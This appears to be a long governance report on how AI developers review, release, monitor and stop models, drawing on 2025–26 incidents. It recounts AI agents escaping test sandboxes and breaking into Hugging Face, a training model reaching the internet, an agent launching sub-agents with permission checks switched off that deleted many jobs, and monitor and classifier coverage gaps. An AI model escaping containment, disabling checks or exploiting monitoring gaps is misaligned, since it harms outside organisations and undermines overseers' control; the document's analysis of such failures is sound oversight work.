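A new model is the largest change an AI developer makes, and nobody can review it line by line. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions based on what a model can do. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews OpenAI's separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation that leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

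Rapid releases put pressure on this review as well. When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That may be true for known dangers that a test can measure repeatedly, but it is less convincing for new kinds of behaviour, because someone has to notice them before anyone can automate a test.

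A review just before public release also comes too late for some of the risk. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers models in internal use only when the risk comes from getting around oversight. After the attack, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules and tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

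A model should pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Safety cases, which OpenAI proposed in September 2026, suit these reviews well. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries.

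For example, a case that a model can't harm outside systems during a test would break that claim into smaller ones, such as that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that a monitor stops any escape attempt, and that somebody is on call to end the run. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as the result of a connection test run that morning. Reviewers then look for the claim with the weakest support.

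Such an argument might have helped OpenAI in July. Anyone writing it would have had to explain why a package service with its own internet connection counted as part of a closed network. It would not have revealed the unknown flaw in that service, but it might have prompted the company to move the service offline.

Writing and challenging a safety case can take weeks, so a safety case suits a new model but not a daily code change. The most likely failure is that the team building the model writes the case after the launch date is set and collects only supporting evidence. A reviewer from outside the team should argue against it. The case also applies only to the setting it describes, so a model that gets new tools or wider access needs a new one.

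### Releasing in stages

Once a release meets its conditions, the team can roll it out in stages, as in the release checklist, to limit the damage from flaws that every earlier step missed. This delays the release for most users and requires the team to support two versions at once.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal rare flaws. If a flaw causes trouble in one session out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of triggering it, while a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Teams that move on after an hour without problems may learn very little. They also need to know what to look for, because a flaw that lets strangers read private files produces no error messages.

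A team can expand an agent's permissions in stages, just as it can expand the agent's audience. A new model might start by reading files and drafting changes, then get permission to make changes that are easy to reverse, and only later get permission to send messages or delete data. Customers who want the full product at once will have to wait, and the staging won't help if the model behaves differently when it has more permissions.

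### The emergency route

Some changes, such as a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, can't wait for the normal process. If the company has no official shortcut, engineers will invent one during the crisis, probably by using an administrator's account to switch off the checks.

An official emergency route should be narrow, with each change containing only the fix. Two people on call approve it, each with a physical security key. The fastest automatic checks still run, and a full review follows within one working day. If nobody does that review, the system should alert a named manager. It should not reverse the change automatically, because that could reopen the vulnerability.

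The emergency route can save many hours when a fix is urgent, but hurried engineers make mistakes, and an attacker with stolen credentials would much prefer a route with fewer checks. The attacker who used several engineers' tokens against LiteLLM would have had an easier time with one. Engineers also tend to send ordinary changes through any faster route. Each emergency change needs both a quick review and a full one, so heavy use adds to the queue the route was meant to avoid. If more than a few percent of changes go this way, the normal process is probably too slow and needs fixing.

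The exception should cover only the repair. OpenAI's staff were right to patch Artifactory quickly in July, but restarting the tests two days later was less urgent and should have waited for a full review.

### How this compares with NIST's framework

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is the best-known American guidance on the subject. Version 1.1, issued in February 2022, appears to be the latest final edition. Booth and colleagues published the draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, and comments closed at the end of January 2026.

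The framework recommends that organisations prepare their people, processes and technology; protect software from tampering; produce releases with few vulnerabilities; and respond to the vulnerabilities that remain. It also recommends choosing practices according to risk, which is the reasoning behind grading changes. The draft adds a practice on improving the process over time, as Anthropic did when it rebuilt its review system, and another on robust and reliable updates, which staged release can support.

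Ordinary software guidance does not cover everything an AI developer changes. For example, a flawed training task can do harm even if the code has no vulnerabilities. A company that trains models should therefore read NIST (2025) together with the companion document it lists, SP 800-218A, which contains practices specific to developing AI models.

The framework describes outcomes and leaves the methods to each organisation, so it is useful to companies of any size and has aged well. But it also means a company under pressure has to work out for itself how many changes a reviewer can handle and which ones may skip human review. Booth and colleagues suggest using the framework's vocabulary to set requirements for suppliers. A developer that does so should also ask each supplier how many changes one person reviews in a day, because a supplier can truthfully report that it reviews all its code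 even if most reviews are approvals without comment.

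## Why known controls are postponed, and who can stop a release

A company can have sound review procedures and still ship too early, because the people who set the launch date can often overrule the people who find a problem. Many of the controls that would have prevented recent incidents were well known. If leaders knowingly postponed them to meet a schedule, the binding constraint is the incentives that led to poor practice.

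### Warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation republished as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The workers said OpenAI added no protections. Staff had also asked about vulnerabilities in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and they said the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

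The Reuters report carried by NDTV describes complaints going back years. Staff raised them with senior leaders and the board, and some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and later shared it with some board members. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems.

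OpenAI told the Times that it takes every security concern seriously but needs to move faster. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Neither published reply addresses what the executives reportedly said about release dates.

Most of the people making these claims are anonymous, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. But Times reporters saw the employees' messages, and OpenAI has since confirmed part of the complaint. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training and inference run in which models used tools.

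When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, well before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, OpenAI built that system after it knew what the attack looked like. Its staff had also dismissed a real alert on 27 June, so more alerts might not have been enough.

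Hindsight makes the warnings look stronger too. In any large company, some employees will think the next release is premature, and nobody knows how many similar warnings executives have set aside without harm.

### Who pays for delay and who pays for a breach

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that because competition is so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

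*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues more generally that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. In one example, American banks usually had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals. British banks could more easily blame the customer, so they grew careless and suffered more fraud.

An AI developer that delays a release bears the cost itself, but other people bear part of the cost of a breach. Hugging Face, for instance, had to deal with a break-in that began in OpenAI's tests. Suppose installing a control delays a release at a cost of D to the developer. The control lowers the probability of a breach by Δp, the breach would do damage L, and the developer would bear a share s of that damage. Waiting pays for the developer only if

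s × Δp × L > D.

For society as a whole, all the damage counts, so s drops out and waiting is worthwhile more often. The table uses invented figures and assumes a breach would do $1 billion of damage.

| | Cost of delay | Believed fall in breach probability | Share of damage the developer must bear for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $40 million | 10 points | 40% |
| Stronger competition | $80 million | 10 points | 80% |
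| Risk underestimated | $40 million | 5 points | 80% |
| Both | $80 million | 5 points | 160% |

In the last row, the developer would ship without the control even if it had to pay for all the damage. Making developers liable for breaches would therefore not be enough if they also underestimate the risk. Much of the extra cost from competition isn't a loss to society, because customers who don't want to wait can buy from a rival.

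Developers can easily underestimate a risk when failures are rare. Sam Altman says in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* that he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours because the agent seemed to behave reasonably. He worries that everybody will do the same because failures, though potentially catastrophic, are rare. If a shortcut fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who takes it every working day for a year has about a 78% chance of never seeing it fail, but a company with 1,000 such people should expect about 250 failures in that year.

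This explanation works best for controls that require a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, so executives in a hurry had a reason to postpone it. But nobody at Anthropic gained anything by leaving a source map in the Claude Code package, and a list of permitted files would not have delayed any release. Mistakes like that look more like inattention, although incentives also influence what a company focuses on.

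### When the companies did slow down

DePue's claim is too strong if he means that AI companies never give up speed for security, because both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. But a company that slows down only after a public failure may just be reacting to a loss it can finally see.

| Step | When | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers and halts most new features | From early April | Two public leaks in late March |
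| OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model | By 20 July | New kinds of failure in internal use |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI reportedly reassigns a quarter of its production engineers | August | The Hugging Face break-in and Hacktron's intrusion |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | From 20 September | A model in training had reached the internet |
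| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The September escape and its researchers' concerns |

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argues that the company fixes problems only once they emerge. The dates mostly support him, since nearly all of OpenAI's steps followed a known failure. One partial exception is the long-running model, whose failures staff noticed during limited internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that existing evaluations had missed these failures and that the company used the failures to build new evaluations.

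OpenAI says the new security requirements brought great cost and delay to its frontier research, and on 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Brockman called the changes a very painful reset of many processes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). Rivals could keep going, a contrast PYMNTS drew in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The report that engineers were reassigned is less certain than the pauses because it comes from one unnamed source.

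GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that an internal warning can stop a release. DT Next reports that OpenAI withheld the model because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Earlier in the year, executives had reportedly answered a similar concern by pointing to the schedule. But by September the company had been through two escapes and intense public scrutiny, so another failure would have done it far more damage. It's hard to tell whether OpenAI had become better at listening to its researchers or just expected a failure to be more damaging.

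OpenAI had already shown it could put off launches for other reasons. In December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained users, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The company reportedly gave lower priority to advertising, a shopping tool and a health agent, and ChatGPT's managers had to report progress daily (The Hans India's *ChatGPT Restored After Brief Outage as OpenAI Enters ‘Code Red’ Mode*). It could probably have organised a similar effort on test monitoring the following spring if its leaders had considered the danger as urgent as losing users.

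Outsiders who report flaws have noticed the same priorities. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, said his group's report of a serious ChatGPT flaw stalled until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. The group received $500 for it. In November, after Reuters asked about employees' complaints, OpenAI announced another security sprint with Cathedral Systems and more than quadrupled its rewards for critical findings. Exceptional findings can now earn up to $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

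Anthropic's effort in April is better evidence that a company will sometimes give up other work for security before an incident. Anthropic says most of the work took place before the July incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move of 150 engineers as a response to them. Researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. The strict criteria for returning to normal work probably helped, because without such criteria people tend to go back as soon as they are needed for the next launch.

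The Claude Code and website leaks had embarrassed Anthropic only days earlier and may have made the case for the work easier to win, although the company's stated reasons don't include them.

The April work also didn't cover the systems that failed publicly that summer. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had made a large sacrifice and still left this gap, so incentives can't be the whole explanation, and the company also needed to know where it was exposed.

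### Anthropic's changed pledge

A company can resist commercial pressure by making a promise before the pressure arrives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties required safeguards to what its models can do, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

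A serious argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, its customers and staff may move to less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. But the exception applies exactly when competition is tightest, which is when a pledge is most needed. The old pledge required Anthropic to wait even when D in the formula was high, whereas under the new policy a high D can justify going ahead.

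Two months later, Anthropic halted most new features anyway. This suggests a company's leaders can choose to slow down without a binding pledge, but outsiders can no longer count on them to do so. In August, Anthropic distinguished between putting safety ahead of speed inside one company and slowing the whole field, and called for a lawful and verifiable way to slow the field. If every developer had to wait, each would lose far fewer customers to rivals.

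### Microsoft after the 2023 intrusion

Microsoft has been trying to change its security culture for longer than any AI developer has. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

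The key dated from 2016 and should no longer have worked. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. Stopping removed the risk of another such outage but left old keys in use. Customers notice an outage within minutes and complain, whereas an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider postponing new cloud features until security had substantially improved.

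Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it a month after the board's report. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to progress. By September 2024, Microsoft said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative. It also moved its signing keys into protected hardware and automated their replacement, which fixed the failure the board found.

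Later evidence is mixed. In July 2025, attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, broke into many organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patches proved incomplete. Customers ran the affected servers themselves, so the attack is weak evidence about Microsoft's cloud. A flaw that the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that month counts more against the programme, because it was in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, and protecting identities was one of the programme's main aims. The flaw could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's accounts. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign of abuse.

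A company with as much old software as Microsoft would probably have serious flaws whatever its culture, and nobody can count the breaches the programme prevented. But Microsoft was still finding dangerous weaknesses in a priority area nearly two years after the programme began. AI developers should not expect a sprint of a few weeks or months to be enough.

### Who may stop a run or a release

A head of security can press for rules that stop the company from settling every disagreement in favor of the launch date, even though they can't change how competitive the market is.

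The September escape at OpenAI shows what can happen when such rules are unclear. A model in training reached an outside chatbot, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But the run continued until someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the escape. The run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

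OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a job involving agents must have an approved safety case, and that no job can continue if Control Room fails. This solves the mechanical problem of cutting off a job, but a person or a monitoring system still has to decide to do it.

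The power to stop should be much wider than the power to restart. A reasonable division for a large developer would be:

| Decision | Who may take it | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run or withdraw a release | Anyone on call | Nobody until a review is complete |
| Restart a run | The heads of security and research together | The chief executive, in writing |
| Block a planned release | The head of security, if a written condition is unmet | The chief executive, in writing, with notice to the board |
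| Release despite a risk of severe, irreversible harm to outsiders | The board's safety committee | Nobody inside the company |

People on call will stop some runs needlessly, but that is usually worth it. If a day's pause costs $1 million and would prevent a breach costing $100 million, pausing makes sense whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. The company should never penalise someone for a false alarm raised in good faith, or the next person will hesitate. If researchers face several needless stops a week, the company should improve the monitor.

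Whoever can block a release should not report to someone with a launch target. The usual solution is for the head of security to report to the chief executive and meet regularly with the board's committee without other managers present. Employees told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, make many of OpenAI's day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman, the chief executive, isn't closely involved. If so, a disagreement between Brockman and Stuckey might never reach Altman.

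NDTV reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, is also in charge of its current effort to secure its internal systems. He can move engineers to this work immediately, whereas a security chief might have to ask for them. But he also has to choose between security and his own products. He could reasonably run the repairs while somebody else decides when they are finished.

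Someone must still be able to overrule a security team that blocks a release, since the team can be wrong and has little to gain from shipping. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows the company's leaders to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release, but says only that the advisory group "may" review these decisions. Requiring the group's review for every model above a stated level of capability would be safer.

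When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In principle, this unusual duty keeps directors from weighing lost sales. It helps only if the decision reaches them in time, so they should hear of a dispute before the launch, not in a quarterly summary.

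A block should last until the missing condition is met. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described the company's rule for training runs this way in August (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). A team under pressure can wait out a block that ends on a fixed date.

### Recording exceptions and making them expire

Companies will sometimes have good reasons to launch without a control. The record of each exception should list the missing control, what its absence exposes, any temporary protection, the person who accepted the risk and the date the permission expires. The person who accepts the risk should be senior enough to delay the launch, because an engineer who can't delay it has no real choice about accepting the risk.

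Exceptions should expire after 30 days at most, and sooner if the model or its access changes. When an exception expires, the work stops unless someone more senior than the last approver renews the exception. A second renewal goes to the board's committee. A company that grants four exceptions a week with no expiry date will have 208 open after a year. If each expires after 30 days and nobody renews any, about 17 will be open at a time, few enough for one person to know them all.

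Renewing exceptions takes executives' time, and busy executives may sign renewals without reading them. A monthly report that counts open exceptions and lists the oldest first makes unread renewals easier to notice. It also lets the board see postponed security work before an incident exposes it.

An employee's warning about a missing control should start the same process. Within a few days, a named executive would have to fix the problem, explain in writing why it isn't a problem, or sign an exception. If OpenAI had worked this way when the two employees wrote their emails, an executive who wanted to keep to the schedule would have had to sign a statement that the company was testing its newest models without adequate monitoring, and say when that would end.

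## Checking that the controls work

An executive who signs an exception at least knows that a control is missing. A company is in more danger when everyone assumes a control in its policy is running, but some traffic bypasses it without triggering an alarm.

### Eleven months without a classifier

In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with safeguard classifiers that block help with making biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August.

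The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to test it.

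The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged, so anyone checking the logs for missed warnings would have found nothing.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and discovered the gap some time later. The report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to get an API key, a credential that lets software use the models directly. The classifier gap ended that month. One discovery may have led to the other, though The Next Web doesn't connect them.

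To look for harm, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful work.

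Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

The review is fairly reassuring, but it was weakest at catching careful attackers. Red-teaming work would have given them ideal cover, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had been a real attempt, staff had about an 8% chance of reading it. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some harmful conversations.

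Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. That was a sensible conclusion, and Anthropic has already found one such problem. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. As thezvi points out, such mistakes are worrying because of how long they last and how much they affect.

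### Five measures

A security team can track this kind of failure with five numbers.

| Measure | What to count | Example from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of each channel's traffic on which the control ran | 0% of Anthropic's contractor chats |
| Time to detect | From the start of a failure until somebody recognises it | Several weeks for the contractors' API key |
| Time to contain | From recognition until the exposure ends | 90 minutes for the same key |
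| Age of exceptions | Time since somebody last approved each one | Up to 11 months for Anthropic's internal-use setting |
| Dismissed warnings later proved right | Their share of all the dismissals that somebody rechecks | OpenAI's alert of 27 June |

Coverage matters as much as the quality of the control. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests it examines but runs on only 90% of traffic. Overall it catches

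0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

Out of 1,000 prohibited requests, the classifier examines 900 and misses 45 of those. The other 100 never reach it. Halving the classifier's miss rate would stop about 22 more requests, while halving the number that never reach it would stop about 47 more and may take only a change of settings.

This calculation assumes that prohibited requests are spread evenly. Somebody who knows about the uncovered 10% will send every prohibited request through it, and the classifier will catch none of them. An average can hide this gap. If contractor chats had made up 1% of Anthropic's traffic, for example, overall coverage would have been 99%. Reports should therefore give the coverage of the worst channel, which corresponds to the lowest point of Varian's wall.

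Monitoring has the same problem. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic that its monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2%, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. At that rate, the monitors had about a 1% chance of sampling any of the six runs that attacked real organisations.

Without coverage, it's also hard to find out afterwards what happened. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

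The two time measures need to stay separate. Anthropic's response was excellent: it cut off the contractors' API key within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the contractors had already been able to use the key for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. If a company reported only its response time, a rather bad incident like this one would look much less serious than it was.

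Time to detect can also mislead, because it includes only detected failures. Finding an eleven-month-old gap makes the average much worse, even though the company is now safer. A board that rewards managers for a low average gives them a reason not to look for old problems.

Measuring the age of exceptions works only if the list of exceptions is complete. Anthropic's setting would probably not have been on any list, because nobody seems to have decided that 50,000 contractors should be exempt. The list should come from an automatic search for every setting that can switch off a control, and each setting should have a named owner who has to justify it. The search will turn up many harmless settings at first, and sorting through them will take someone several tedious weeks.

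A team can check for wrongly dismissed warnings by having a second person recheck a random sample. Waiting until an incident proves a warning right, as happened with OpenAI's June alert, is far too slow. If a team dismissed 500 warnings and a recheck of 50 finds one that was right, the best estimate is that ten of the 500 were right. The true number could plausibly be anything from one to about fifty, so a small sample can reveal a problem but can't measure it well.

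### Ways of testing a control

The simplest test is to send a harmless request that the classifier is set to block through every channel every day, and check that the system both blocks and logs it. If Anthropic had done this on its feedback platforms in May 2025, it would probably have found the gap within a day. Once set up, the test takes almost no effort to run. It doesn't work if somebody forgets to list a channel, or if the account that sends the request has its own exemption.

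Such a test can show that a control is running, but not that it would stop someone trying to get past it. To find that out, a company needs people to attack the control.

Internal attack exercises can test systems that no outsider sees, including feedback platforms and monitoring. They mainly require skilled staff time and cause some disruption. They also depend on what the testers think of attacking, and colleagues tend to share the same blind spots. In February and March 2026, Anthropic gave a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, three weeks to attack its monitoring system from within. The tester found several new weaknesses, though none was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Since one person found these in three weeks, the result suggests that there are more to find. The exercise did not target the classifier gap, which was open throughout those weeks.

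The scope of an attack exercise is easy to overstate. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) needed a correction three days after publication to clarify that an exercise had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers of a test result should ask for a list of what the testers did not attack.

Bounty programmes for outside researchers bring in many more people with different habits, and the company pays them only when they find something. Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined, which implies that outsiders still have an advantage. On thezvi's reading, the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so a specialist team with good access may outperform both internal testers and bounty participants. But bounty researchers can attack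 only what they can reach from outside, and somebody has to read their reports properly, which did not happen at Lovable.

Outside security firms can work inside the network under contract. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) used external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its account of what the models had done in both companies' networks. Such firms have seen many other intrusions, so they may recognise signs that staff would overlook. But the client usually sets the scope and pays, and a firm that hopes for more work has some reason to soften its findings.

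How often a company tests its controls matters as well as who tests them. During its two-week training pause in August, OpenAI hardened its research environments, had people attack them and expanded its monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The September escape began about a month later with a DNS misconfiguration. Either the testers missed the misconfiguration or somebody introduced it afterwards.

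In both cases, a short sprint was not enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI's new controls also include continuous security testing. This should be more valuable than the further sprint OpenAI announced with Cathedral in November. A sprint is a good way to clear a backlog of known problems, but its results are weak evidence of how secure the system is a month later.

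### Replaying a past incident

In a replay, a team feeds the records of an old incident into its current monitoring system to see whether and when it raises an alert. This puts no real system at risk, and the team can repeat it after every change. According to Business Today, the first alert in OpenAI's replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. An alert at that point would have left plenty of time to stop the tests.

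The replay is good evidence that OpenAI has fixed a specific weakness, but weak evidence about the next attack. OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like, and recorded agents can't react to the controls. If a monitor blocks a live agent's first attempt, the agent may try something the monitor handles less well. The replay also doesn't test how the person who receives the alert responds.

Even if the case had been new to the system, OpenAI would learn very little from one success in one attempt. A monitor that catches only 5% of attacks would pass such a test one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 86% of attacks of a given kind, a company would need it to catch 20 out of 20 unfamiliar examples.

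Developers could get unfamiliar examples from one another. Records of Anthropic's incidents would test OpenAI's monitors much better than OpenAI's own records would, if the people who build the monitors had not seen them. But the records contain details of real victims' systems and of working attacks, so someone would have to edit them before they were shared.

OpenAI's September escape is stronger evidence than the replay because it was a real incident that happened after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. The system did well to flag the escape within 15 minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours because the automatic stop didn't work. A replay that checks only for alerts would not have found that fault.

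### What invited reviewers can see

All of these tests leave outsiders relying on what the company chooses to tell them. Several kinds of outside check now exist or are on the way, and they differ in what the checker can see, who pays and what happens after a bad result.

At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, assessed the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they would publish their findings independently. METR is funded mainly by donations, so it doesn't depend on a laboratory's fees, but it does depend on being invited back. A critical finding could embarrass OpenAI, but OpenAI wouldn't have to change anything in response. Reviewing what the agents did also doesn't establish whether the new controls run everywhere.

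Anthropic has given METR more access to documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR saw five passages that the public version leaves out and a supplement that included Anthropic's internal review of the report. The classifier gap was open at the time, but it concerned a different section. Reviewing that section would probably not have helped much either, because reading documents can hardly reveal a problem that their writers do not know about.

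Of the reviewers of the August report that The Next Web describes, the one with the widest access was an instance of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models. It had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and checked the section on misalignment in 24 minutes. Anthropic published its criticisms and called them fair, including one that a mechanism for keeping data out of training had failed repeatedly. This kind of review can quickly find claims that contradict a company's own records, but it can't replace an outside reviewer, because the model has an obvious conflict of interest and nobody outside the company can tell what it missed.

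Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can require an outside review of these reports but did not ask for one in August. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, notes that the company commits only to "work towards a practice of" seeking such reviews. Confidentiality is not a convincing reason to go without a reviewer, because Anthropic had already shown METR all the text it redacted from a pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

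### Rating the promises

The non-profit SaferAI rates companies without needing their permission. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

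These scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes, and that their scoring involves judgement. The company with the best-rated framework ran its feedback platforms without biological classifiers from May 2025 onwards.

The ratings are more useful for showing who is responsible for catching such problems. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit, meaning staff who check other departments' work without reporting to those departments. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Other industries have long had both, and setting them up requires appointing a few people and giving them some authority.

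A low rating has no direct consequence, though some laws now refer to the same frameworks. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle internal use of models, and can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own. The fine is small if delaying a launch would cost tens of millions. Penalizing developers for breaking their own commitments also encourages vague ones, because a company that says it "may consider" pausing would be hard to find in violation if it didn't pause.

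### Audits with real access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. It calls for independent auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential material, including model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The audit would cover the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only in-house.

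Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more access and less trust in the company's statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth the auditor could rule out significant deception.

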